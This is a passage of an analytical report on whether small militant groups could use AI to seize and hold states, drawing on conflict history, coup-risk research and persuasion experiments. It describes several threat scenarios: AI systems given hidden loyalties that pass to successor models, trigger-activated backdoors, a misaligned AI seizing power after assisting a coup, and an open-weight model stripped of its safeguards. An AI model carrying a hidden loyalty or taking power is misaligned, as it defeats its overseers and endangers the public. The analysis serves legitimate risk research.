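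But from December 2022, JAS and its new leader, Bakura Doro, took most of the Lake Chad islands from ISWAP, including ISWAP's headquarters and main market. International Crisis Group's *JAS vs. ISWAP* (2024) attributes this partly to ISWAP's own rules. After its victory in 2021, ISWAP disarmed the defeated fighters and forbade them to rob Muslims. Thousands surrendered to the authorities, and others kept fighting. ISWAP also failed to pay its own men the regular salaries it had promised. One of its commanders on the lake demanded salaries, all the loot his band captured and some protection from ISWAP's courts. When the leadership refused, he joined JAS.

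In Olson's model, the bandit is one person who gives up loot today and collects taxes tomorrow. In ISWAP, the fighters gave up the loot and the leaders collected the taxes. A ruler who stops fighters from looting has to pay them some other way, and losing the islands made this harder by cutting ISWAP's tax income. Its herders also began to leave because it could no longer protect them from JAS.

ISWAP recovered inland and captured military bases in 2025. JAS kept the islands, where the looting returned, according to ADF Magazine's *Terrorist Resurgence in Lake Chad Basin Leads to More Attacks* (2025). Although ISWAP treated civilians better than JAS did, it still relied on fear. Samuel describes how in June 2024 it killed more than 120 people in the village of Faduma Koloram, after local vigilantes had fatally wounded two of its fighters and the villagers refused to name the vigilantes. In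 2025, civilians near the lake faced punishment from JAS for paying taxes to ISWAP.

Juelich found that both factions used AI, but their politics better explain the main events. JAS and ISWAP split over the treatment of civilians in 2016, and JAS began its advance across the islands before Islamic State started training ISWAP in AI around 2023. The comparison cannot rule out that AI affected the later fighting, because nobody has measured how much each faction used it.

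The two factions also differed in ways other than how they governed. ISWAP had money and instructors from Islamic State, while many JAS fighters came from communities on the lake and knew the water. The region's armies concentrated on ISWAP, which gave JAS time to regroup, according to allAfrica's *Boko Haram's Resurgence Deepens Complex Security Crisis in Nigeria, Chad, Others* (2025). Hudson Institute's *Boko Haram 2.0* gives more weight to commanders' rivalries and personal interests than to ideology. Two factions are too few to show which of these causes mattered most, but they do show that a group can hold remote territory for years by plunder, at least where the state is weak, and that a group that governs well enough to please civilians may lose some of its fighters by doing so.

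### Iraq after 2003

The invasion of Iraq is a test of what overwhelming force can do without an accepted plan for what comes next. The United States and its allies attacked in March 2003 with well over 100,000 troops, complete control of the air and precision weapons that no armed group could match. Baghdad fell in three weeks.

In May 2003 the American administrator of Iraq, Paul Bremer, barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment and dissolved the army. The orders put several hundred thousand people out of work, many of them with military training and access to weapons. They also removed many of the people who knew how to run ministries and keep order. Sunni Arabs, who had dominated the old state, saw little place for themselves in the new one, and most of them boycotted the election of January 2005. An insurgency grew, and by 2006 Sunni and Shia militias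 were fighting a civil war in Baghdad while American soldiers patrolled the city.

Violence in Iraq fell steeply from 2007, after the United States sent about 30,000 more troops and began paying Sunni fighters to guard their own districts instead of attacking Americans. About 100,000 men eventually joined these local forces. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro concluded in *Testing the Surge* (2012) that neither the extra troops nor the deals would have been enough alone. The Shia-led government in Baghdad later gave permanent jobs to only some of the Sunni fighters. By 2014 many Sunnis were bitter enough to tolerate Islamic State, whose commanders included officers from the army that Bremer had dissolved.

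The invasion of Iraq had some political success. The constitution that Iraqis approved in 2005 is still in force, and the United States never meant to govern the country for long. American weapons removed Saddam quickly, but the Americans still needed Iraqis willing to police the streets, and they had to recruit them district by district from among people who had been shooting at American troops. A small group that used AI to paralyse an army would also have to recruit local police, and it would have no army of its own to keep order in the meantime.

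### Ruling with little consent

Since conquered people often obey rulers they detest, repression and foreign help might keep a small group in office without any programme at all.

Levitsky and Way provide some of the best evidence for this objection. By their account, the KGB, the Soviet security service, had roughly 11 million informers, and Vietnam's security service had up to a million agents. Revolutionary governments could also count on their troops to obey orders to fire on crowds, as in Beijing in 1989. Many other dictatorships would have hesitated. Foreign forces can also keep a government in power or restore it. After the Hungarian uprising of 1956, Soviet tanks restored communist rule, which then lasted more than thirty years. Assad lost control of most of Syria in the civil war and won much of it back after Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed militias came to his aid.

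But all these rulers had many helpers, as Weber and Arendt would have expected. A foreign patron can supply helpers and later withdraw them, as happened to Hungary's communists in 1989 and Assad in 2024. Levitsky and Way note that every communist regime that survived into this century came from a violent revolution. Soviet aid strengthened several of these regimes, but the ruling parties of Angola, Cuba, Mozambique and Vietnam all stayed in power for more than three decades after it ended.

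A few small forces have taken over a country, usually with foreign help. In June 1954 Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel, invaded Guatemala with about 480 men whom the CIA had armed and trained. They won few fights, but a CIA radio station exaggerated their strength, and army officers who feared that American troops would follow forced President Jacobo Árbenz to resign. Castillo Armas became president and held power until a palace guard killed him three years later.

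In Zanzibar in January 1964, John Okello led several hundred poorly armed men who overthrew the sultan's government in a day. Okello had no party, and the presidency went to Abeid Karume, whose Afro-Shirazi Party had won a majority of the votes but not of the seats in the previous year's election. Within about two months Karume had shut Okello out of the islands, and Karume ruled until his assassination in 1972.

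Seychelles is the strongest evidence that a small group can install a lasting government. In June 1977, while President James Mancham was abroad, perhaps 60 to 200 armed men took over the islands, which had about 60,000 people and almost no army. They made the prime minister, France-Albert René, president. He survived an attack by foreign mercenaries in 1981 and stayed in office until 2004, so his rule easily meets the working measure of lasting control. But René was already in government, his party had won nearly half the vote in 1974, and Tanzania sent troops to protect him.

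## Could AI replace the people a ruler depends on?

Small groups that took over a country have always needed other people to run it. In Seychelles René relied on Tanzanian troops, and in Guatemala Castillo Armas relied on the army he inherited. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could end this dependence. If machines that always obeyed one person could do the work of soldiers, officials and police officers, a group of fifty might no longer fail for lack of people. The historical record would then be a poor guide, because in every past case the ruler's helpers could refuse.

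### Why rulers need supporters

The best-known account of this dependence is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who has some say in who rules. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. In a democracy W may be close to half the voters, and in a military dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers.

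Rulers stay in power by giving their coalition, the supporters they depend on, more than a challenger could credibly promise. A ruler with $10 million to spend and a coalition of 100 can give each supporter $100,000. With a coalition of a million, each would get $10, so the ruler does better to spend the money on roads or courts that everyone can use.

Supporters who switch sides also risk losing their place, because a challenger who wins may drop some of the people who helped. A defector's chance of keeping a place is roughly W/S, where W is the number of supporters a ruler needs and S is the number of possible supporters. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters out of 100,000 possible ones, that chance is about 1 percent, so most supporters stay loyal.

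AI could replace most of a ruler's supporters much more easily than all of them. A ruler whose machines patrol the streets and keep the records might need only the people who maintain the machines, which would make W much smaller. But those few people could be dangerous. Suppose a dozen engineers can run the machines and the ruler needs ten of them. W/S is then 83 percent, so an engineer who defects can expect a place with the next ruler, who will need the same skills. The engineers could demand a great deal, and one of them might lock the ruler out of the machines. A ruler avoids this problem only if the AI can maintain and protect itself, or if many other people could do the engineers' job.

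Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI gradually took over those roles, most people could lose their influence without anyone plotting against them. Anyone who captured the government would then meet less resistance, because fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order, but the change would not itself put a militant group in power.

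### How a few people could control many machines

Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader, meaning it follows that person's orders even when they are illegal. An army might rush to buy robots during a crisis and have them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. If the head of state later ordered an illegal seizure of power, some of the robots might comply. Human soldiers have often refused such orders, or plotters have feared they would.

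AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced most of a leading company's staff with obedient AI could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, and eventually to systems that the company designed for the army. Researchers have already trained models that hide a behaviour until a trigger appears. In April 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be hard to slip into a prominent model unnoticed. It expects hiding a loyalty to become easier once AI does most of the research and few people see the work.

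The remaining danger is that a handful of people get sole use of the best AI for designing weapons, hacking and planning. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. Rising costs could leave fewer companies building the most advanced models, and executives or officials could claim unrestricted access for themselves, citing security. These dangers reinforce one another. For example, an executive whose models are far better than anyone else's could give them a hidden loyalty that outside auditors lack the tools to find.

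All this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the loyalty scenarios also assume that governments and armies have put such systems in important positions. AI has improved quickly since then, so the first assumption looks more realistic, but armies still depend on human soldiers.

Forethought describes one way to seize power that does not require the state to automate its army. Building a private army used to take years and many people, so governments noticed and stopped it. A company with a large lead in AI might automate its own research, then replace its employees and use the profits to build factories and general-purpose robots. If the government tried to break up the company, the chief executive could order the robots to make small drones and use them against officials and commanders, and no employee would be left to warn anyone. A head of state could do something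 similar by diverting military purchases to a personal guard.

This private route is the closest the study comes to a plan for an outsider, because the company commands none of the state's troops. Its chief executive is still an insider as this report uses the word, and starts with the world's best AI and a vast industrial business. The scenario shows how someone without a military command might seize a state, but it depends on advantages that no militant group has.

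Forethought also thinks that AI could make such a ruler very hard to remove. Strikes would have little effect if machines did the work, and the ruler could even replace the human allies who had helped with the coup. But a misaligned AI, one that does not pursue the goals its developers intended, might help with the coup and later take power for itself. The plotters could then lose control well before the five years that count here as lasting.

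### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar has since given more weight to slower changes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches global problems and careers, she said she still worries about military takeovers but places more importance than Davidson does on wealth and the public's ability to understand events.

Her argument about wealth starts from the fact that nearly everyone can work, and can refuse to. If AI did all the valuable work, a general strike would no longer threaten anyone. She compares this with countries that depend on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong, which would be reassuring for other democracies. Or it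 may have stayed democratic because it depends less on oil, in which case democracies that drew nearly all their revenue from AI would be at greater risk.

In this picture, elections could continue while a few companies shaped the choice of candidates and what voters read. The world is now far from this. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. She also told 80,000 Hours that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI never advanced beyond its current level.

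Her case is therefore a forecast about future systems, and it depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. Anyone who doubts this will happen has much less reason to worry about an all-powerful ruler. Even if she is right, the people who gain influence would be those who already have money and good access to AI, while a group of fifty militants would lose it.

### What would outsiders need?

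Forethought expects the main danger to come from company leaders, heads of state and military officials. It adds that if everyone had the same AI capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because other people could use theirs to stop it. Outsiders would therefore need better AI than their opponents and a way to turn it into physical force.

Small violent groups are badly placed to get better AI. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and the leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Companies may also let defenders use a new model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. A militant group with an open-weight model has a model that anyone can get, and its opponents can often get a better one. Forethought thinks that a lag of a few months could become an enormous gap once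 AI speeds up its own development.

An advantage in AI depends on what each side in a conflict actually uses, and governments can be slow to adopt new technology. Insurgents with a recent open-weight model could be ahead of a poor country's police force that uses no AI. This is probably the most realistic way for outsiders to gain an advantage, but it would be hard to keep, because the government could buy better tools or ask a friendly state for help once it understood the danger. Stealing a model from a leading company would at best bring a group level with that company, which would still have the staff who built it.

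The group would also need computing power. A good personal computer can run one copy of a modest model, which is enough to answer questions. Replacing thousands of officials and guards would mean running many copies of a strong model at once, and that takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. The group could rent the computing power, but the provider would have its payment records and could cut it off. A data centre of its own would use a great deal of electricity and be a fixed target for an air force. Training a leading model would be even harder, since Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

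Software can watch people and write orders, but it cannot arrest anyone. Ukrainian and Russian forces have used drones that steer themselves in the last part of an attack, although human crews launch them and choose most of the targets. Drones are good at killing people and scaring them off roads, but holding a city also involves searching homes, guarding prisoners and settling disputes. No government yet relies mainly on robots for these tasks. An estimate cited by Forethought put the cost of running a humanoid robot at about $18 an hour in early 2025 and suggested that mass production could bring it below $1. Humanoid robots would still need major technical progress to match people at every task.

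To build robots, the group would need a factory, and it would have to hold the territory around it long enough to finish the work. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had years to build up its strength in Idlib, but with Turkish troops nearby to deter an attack. Most groups have to choose between hiding, which rules out a factory, and holding territory, which gives the state a target. The company in Forethought's scenario avoids this choice because its factories are legal and look like ordinary business.

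A group that needed fewer people would have fewer possible informers, but it would still have to buy chips, motors and explosives, and a large order can expose it just as surely as an informer can.

Outsiders might instead recruit someone inside an AI company. Forethought accepts that a senior employee or a foreign adversary could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, though it thinks company leaders are more likely to. If an employee did this for a militant group, the group would depend on that employee, as outsiders who win over a general depend on the general.

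### Two hundred people and a city of two million

Military writers often say that controlling a population takes 20 security personnel for every 1,000 residents. They usually trace the figure to James Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), which compares the numbers of soldiers and police in past operations. Malaya in 1952 and Northern Ireland over more than 25 years both had about 20 per 1,000. At that ratio, a city of 2 million needs 40,000 security personnel, so a group of 200 would need AI to let each member do the work of 200 people.

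Quinlivan related the size of the force to the population because most of its members guard and watch civilians, however few guerrillas there are. So a group would still need a force sized to the population even if it killed most of its armed opponents. But he never offered 20 per thousand residents as a rule, and other operations had very different ratios.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 residents | Number for a city of 2 million | Work per member in a group of 200 |
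|---|---|---|---|
| US constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 4,400 | 22 people's |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | 11,400 | 57 people's |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland | 20 | 40,000 | 200 people's |
| Algeria under the French, at the peak | Nearly 60 | Nearly 120,000 | Nearly 600 people's |
| Chechnya, 2003 | More than 150 | More than 300,000 | More than 1,500 people's |

The Algerian and Chechen figures come from an article published by the U.S. Army. France lost Algeria despite its numbers, and governments tend to send the most troops where resistance is fiercest, so a high figure may reflect strong resistance more than the number of troops needed for control. McGrath, in *Troop Density*, examined seven operations and found that the figure of 20 rested on questionable assumptions. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016), US Army analysts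 who studied 42 insurgencies put the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000, with more needed as violence rises. Quinlivan himself called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and said that numbers alone did not guarantee success.

The lower figures favour a small group, but they come from easier situations. Germany had surrendered, and nine American divisions had occupied the American zone before the constabulary took over. The United Nations had the same ratio of 2.2 per 1,000 in Cambodia in the early 1990s, and Quinlivan judged that its force could not plausibly have controlled or protected the population. Militants who had just seized a city would probably face conditions closer to those in Malaya than those in occupied Germany.

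Automating most of the work is not enough. If AI does a share *a* of it, the number of people still needed in the Malayan case is:

40,000 × (1 − a)

At 90 percent automation, the group needs 4,000 people, 20 times as many as it has. At 99 percent, it needs 400. Its 200 members are enough only at 99.5 percent, and only if there are no casualties or defections. The last few percent would include the hardest jobs to automate, such as dealing with a hostile crowd or repairing broken machines.

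If robots could do everything a police officer does, about 8,000 of them could replace the 40,000 people, because Forethought estimates that AI could work about five times as many hours a year as a person. At $18 an hour, running them all year would cost about $1.3 billion. At $1 an hour it would cost about $70 million, which a large drug cartel could afford.

If prices fell that far, money would be a smaller obstacle than obtaining 8,000 robots that neither the manufacturer nor the government could switch off. The group would also face a government that could buy the same machines. At $1 an hour, a state spending $1 billion a year could run about 114,000 of them. Cheap robots would weaken the link between population and power, but they would not by themselves favour the smaller side.

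### What surveillance has done for autocrats

AI has already begun to take over the work of watching a ruler's citizens. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany's secret police had one spy for every 66 citizens. At that rate, a city of 2 million would need about 30,000 spies. The paper argues that modern governments can watch their citizens with fewer people, by buying surveillance tools abroad and training a small group of officials to use them.

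The most careful evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. It used records of 9,267 incidents of unrest and almost 3 million government contracts, according to MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges*. Police bought more of the software in the three months after an incident.

It is harder to show that the software then reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that makes protests more likely. They found that it increased unrest less in places where the police had already bought more of the software. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference. This is good evidence that the technology itself helped suppress protest.

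Police forces that bought more of the software later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. AI therefore replaced some of the people the government relied on and made it rely more on others. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Weaker evidence from other dictatorships points in the same direction. Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as AI, lowered the risk of protest. It was also associated with more torture and imprisonment, which should have fallen if digital tools had replaced traditional repression. Governments still send people to arrest the protesters that cameras identify.

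The effect on how long dictatorships last is uncertain. The same three researchers found, according to Democracy Digest, that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years since, but many things besides technology changed after 2000. When Frantz and colleagues directly tested the link between digital repression and survival, they found a small association that was not statistically significant.

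Protest figures can also mislead. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) points out that governments decide how much to repress based on what they expect their opponents to do, and that opponents plan around the repression they expect. A city may have few protests because people are satisfied, afraid, or organising in secret.

All these studies concern governments that already had police forces and official records. An armed group that captures a working state could inherit its surveillance system. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, they gained control of biometric databases that the old government and its foreign backers had built. They also had an army to act on what they found. A group of fifty with the same databases would have far more names than it could pursue.

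### Rules, audits and divided control

The proposed safeguards mostly aim to stop insiders from gaining sole control of AI. Forethought wants AI developers to write explicit rules against coups into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave and guide its training. Models would follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty in an AI system or bypass a company's security. Contracts could apply similar rules to governments, and a head of state could not change a contract alone.

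Such rules are hard to write because rival authorities in a constitutional crisis may each claim that the law is on their side. Developers could train AI to follow an appointed committee's interpretation, but then the committee could stage a coup. Forethought has no complete solution and recommends testing models on a very large number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them. These rules are also much less useful against outsiders, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

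Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties if companies gave them access to a model's internal workings, training data and training code. Dividing development among separate teams would make it harder for one person to tamper with a model. Companies could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that later changes would show.

For the armed forces, Forethought proposes that nobody should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. An army could divide the weapons among officers and require several people to approve a major order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. A more tentative proposal would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. These weapons could still fight foreign invaders and hostile AI systems at home, but only human soldiers could put down a human rebellion. Soldiers would then keep the ability to refuse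 such orders, which AI threatens to remove, but the state would depend more on their loyalty.

A determined leader might abolish these protections before seizing power. Forethought replies that removing some of them requires other people's consent, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they saw an easy chance. This reply is plausible for a company executive who slowly gains control of a powerful system, but less persuasive for a president who already controls the army and has a loyal majority in parliament.

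Protecting against insiders can conflict with protecting against outsiders, because the leaders of a company or agency that alone has a dangerous capability could misuse it, but sharing it with everyone gives it to militants too. Forethought's compromise is to share planning tools widely, give hacking tools first to people who defend important systems, and have several government bodies oversee military AI without releasing it.

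Sharing a model with more trusted organisations also gives thieves more targets. If each organisation that holds a copy has an independent 2 percent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 20 holders loses its copy is about 33 percent. Developers can reduce this risk by letting the organisations use the model through a monitored service instead of giving them the files.

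## Could AI supply a political programme or win consent?

A group without obedient machines has to persuade people to work for it and to accept its rule. Armed movements have usually relied on a political programme, a set of aims, rules and benefits that gives supporters and subjects a reason to back the movement. A chatbot can write a manifesto, a tax code and a draft constitution in an afternoon, but rival groups can use one to do the same.

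### What a programme does for an armed group

AI can help with most of a programme's work, but it can do very little of it alone.

| What a programme does | Can AI do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attracts recruits | It can help | It translates, writes propaganda and talks to sympathisers, but recruits also have to trust the group with their lives |
| Disciplines members | It can help a little | It can keep accounts and flag theft, but fighters want pay or a cause |
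| Gives subjects a reason to comply | It can help | It can argue for the rulers and speed up some services, but it cannot protect a village |
| Settles succession | Hardly at all | It can draft a rule, but commanders have to follow it |
| Wins allies abroad | It can help a little | It can write to foreign governments, but they also judge the group's conduct |

Discipline depends heavily on why people joined. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein compared rebel groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru and argued that groups with money or loot to hand out attracted opportunists, who abused civilians, while poorer groups had to rely on people who shared their aims and would wait for a reward. Software could help a leader spot the opportunists. But ISWAP's leaders already knew what their discontented commander on Lake Chad wanted, and he still joined the rival faction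 when they refused him.

A succession rule depends on trust between commanders, which a long war can build. Machines that obeyed one leader could make succession problems worse, because whoever gained control of them after the leader's death would have little need to respect the rule.

Foreign allies also look at what a group does. Ahmed al-Sharaa broke with al-Qaeda years before he sought recognition as Syria's president. A chatbot might have advised the break, but he still had to make it and fight the people who objected.

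### How well does AI persuade?

The largest experiments come from Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues, many of them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), 19 AI models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

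The models moved opinion by about 8 points when told to be as persuasive as they could, and by nearly 11 when told to use as many facts and as much evidence as possible. Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a short message the model had written. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are some evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting each person's psychological weaknesses.

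Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would most change a person's mind, then used it to choose a small open-weight model's replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a much larger commercial model. Almost anyone, including a small violent group and its opponents, can therefore afford persuasive AI.

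In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report newer experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, whom the researchers paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Among participants who began opposed to a policy, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to people.

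AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

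Election experiments gave similar results. David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to chatbots that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points in later elections. About a third of the US effect remained after a month, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Rand warned that voting intentions differ from actual votes.

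People may also learn to resist AI persuasion. In the experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning before the conversation helped protect participants. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that merely labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

### Why opinion is not obedience

A ruler needs people to do things, often at some risk. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change behaviour as well as opinion. AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points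 in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

These are large effects, but the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated in both experiments. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and increased signatures mainly among those who did. An armed group could therefore expect AI to be more useful for getting sympathisers to act than for getting opponents to help.

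Hackenburg and colleagues describe signing a petition as a relatively low-cost act. Hiding a fighter or informing on a neighbour may cost a person their life. Let *v* be the value that a villager places on helping the group, *r* the chance of punishment for helping, and *h* the harm the punishment would do. The villager helps only if:

*v* > *r* × *h*

Suppose *v* is 10, *h* is 1,000 and the chance of punishment is 2 percent. The expected punishment for helping is 20, so the villager refuses. If a very persuasive chatbot raised *v* by half, to 15, the villager would still refuse. If the group instead drove out the police and the chance of punishment fell to 0.5 percent, the expected punishment would fall to 5 and the villager would help even with *v* still at 10. This agrees with Kalyvas's view that control of a place usually comes before collaboration.

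The sum leaves out what other people do, which can matter more. Someone may agree with a new ruler and still refuse to join the police because nobody else is joining. A private conversation with AI changes one person's mind without showing that person what the neighbours think.

A government already in power could use persuasion much more effectively. It could put its arguments into the chatbot people use every day and repeat them before their effect faded, while blocking its rivals' AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real effect may depend on how often people talk to AI. No experiment has tested years of such conversations under a ruler who also punishes dissent, so the small effect that remains after ten months may understate what a dictatorship could achieve. An outside group would have to seize the state, or at least its communications, before trying this.

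### Extremist chatbots and recruitment

AI might help a small group most with recruitment, because a group of fifty needs relatively few converts. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo 2026) describes two kinds of recruiting work that AI could take over. The Indonesian extremist Aman Abdurrahman built his reputation in prison by translating al-Qaeda and Islamic State texts from Arabic, and his translations inspired many Indonesians to join his pro-Islamic State group. The Malaysian recruiter Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi won followers through informal personal contact on Facebook and Telegram. AI can now translate the texts and hold many such conversations at once. But translating the texts himself also made Abdurrahman a leader, which using a translation program would not do for anyone.

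Chatbots can encourage extremist views. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) tested how general and companion chatbots respond as a user moves from grievance towards extremist belief and possible action. The tests covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Some chatbots reinforced the user's views, while others refused to continue. According to the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, a chatbot made by the far-right platform Gab told a user to "Arm your household now" after several exchanges about crime by migrants.

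These tests show what a chatbot will write to a researcher who is playing a part. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) comes closer to testing real belief. It reports four experiments in which 3,996 American adults discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could make people more likely to believe the theory. Believing a conspiracy theory can be a step towards joining a violent group, but few believers go further.

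Extremists have started to build their own chatbots. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, a self-described Nazi removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and sold access for $14.88, a price that contains a neo-Nazi code. Neither the sale nor the chatbot's answers show that it recruited anyone into a group.

Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, judged that "terrorist chatbots" made to recruit people were still more a fear than a reality. He points out that a user usually has to find such a chatbot and keep talking to it. Yeo (2026) also found no evidence that groups were using chatbots to radicalise people in an organised way. He expects the danger to grow if AI agents can open social media accounts, approach vulnerable people and lead them into private extremist groups.

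In most known cases, people were talking alone to ordinary chatbots. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow, had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot that encouraged him. Singapore detained two teenagers in 2024 who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long conversations with chatbots. Yeo thinks the chatbots strengthened beliefs all three already held, which fits Emily Klein's view that chatbots can speed up an existing move towards violence.

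Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, thinks this private reinforcement is the more likely danger in the near term. It may produce more lone attackers, but a lonely person who becomes violent with a chatbot's encouragement has not joined an organisation and does not take orders from one.

Reaching people is also hard. A Democratic campaign firm sent more than 3 million AI-assisted text messages before the November 2026 American elections, and about 35,000 of them, a little over 1 percent, led to conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If one conversation in 1,000 produced a fighter, which is surely too generous, the same effort would recruit 35 people. That would greatly help a group of fifty planning an attack. But a group that needed 4,000 people to hold a city would need 4 million conversations. At the same response rate, that would take more than 340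 million messages, some of which would reach the police.

### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda and Islamic State supporters both use AI for propaganda, recruitment, security and planning, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State Are Both Adopting AI* describes clear differences in how they approach it. The article, by a researcher who studies militant groups, compares the two movements' propaganda, guides and strategic writings. These differences may count against the idea that AI could supply a group's strategy, since groups with similar tools might then start to behave alike.

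Islamic State set out to hold and display a caliphate immediately, so it rewards supporters who produce quick, visible results. After gunmen killed more than 130 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, its supporters circulated a news bulletin in which an AI-generated presenter celebrated the attack. Al-Qaeda planned for a war of attrition lasting generations and has approached AI more deliberately.

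Islamic State's Afghan branch recommends AI for religious outreach in its magazine but tells readers not to use chatbots for religious decisions, according to tportal's *ISIS počeo koristiti AI*. Its leaders have an interest in this rule because followers could otherwise consult a chatbot instead of them on religious law.

The comparison covers only two movements and relies largely on what they publish, which can be misleading. Islamic State also spent about two years training commanders in Nigeria, which does not fit its reputation for haste. Still, the evidence suggests that a group's programme influences how it uses AI far more than the reverse.

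### Can good services win acceptance?

An armed group might win acceptance by governing well. AI could help a small administration keep land records, answer complaints in several languages and settle routine disputes quickly. Faster courts helped the Taliban, and predictable taxes made ISWAP more tolerable to people around Lake Chad.

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much legitimacy a government gains by performing well. In *Political Man* (1960), Seymour Martin Lipset argued that effective government can build legitimacy over generations. But he also noted that the German and Austrian republics worked reasonably well in the late 1920s even though large parts of their populations never accepted them. Both collapsed in the crises of the 1930s, while Britain and the United States, whose citizens accepted their systems, remained democracies. On this account, a ruler who relies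 on performance alone is in danger as soon as that performance falters.

Claire Mcloughlin's 2015 research review, *When Does Service Delivery Improve the Legitimacy of a Fragile or Conflict-Affected State?*, found no simple link between better services and legitimacy. The effect depended on what people expected, whether they thought the services were fairly shared, and whether they gave the state credit for them. If an armed group ran its clinics with a foreign company's AI, patients might credit the company instead of the group.

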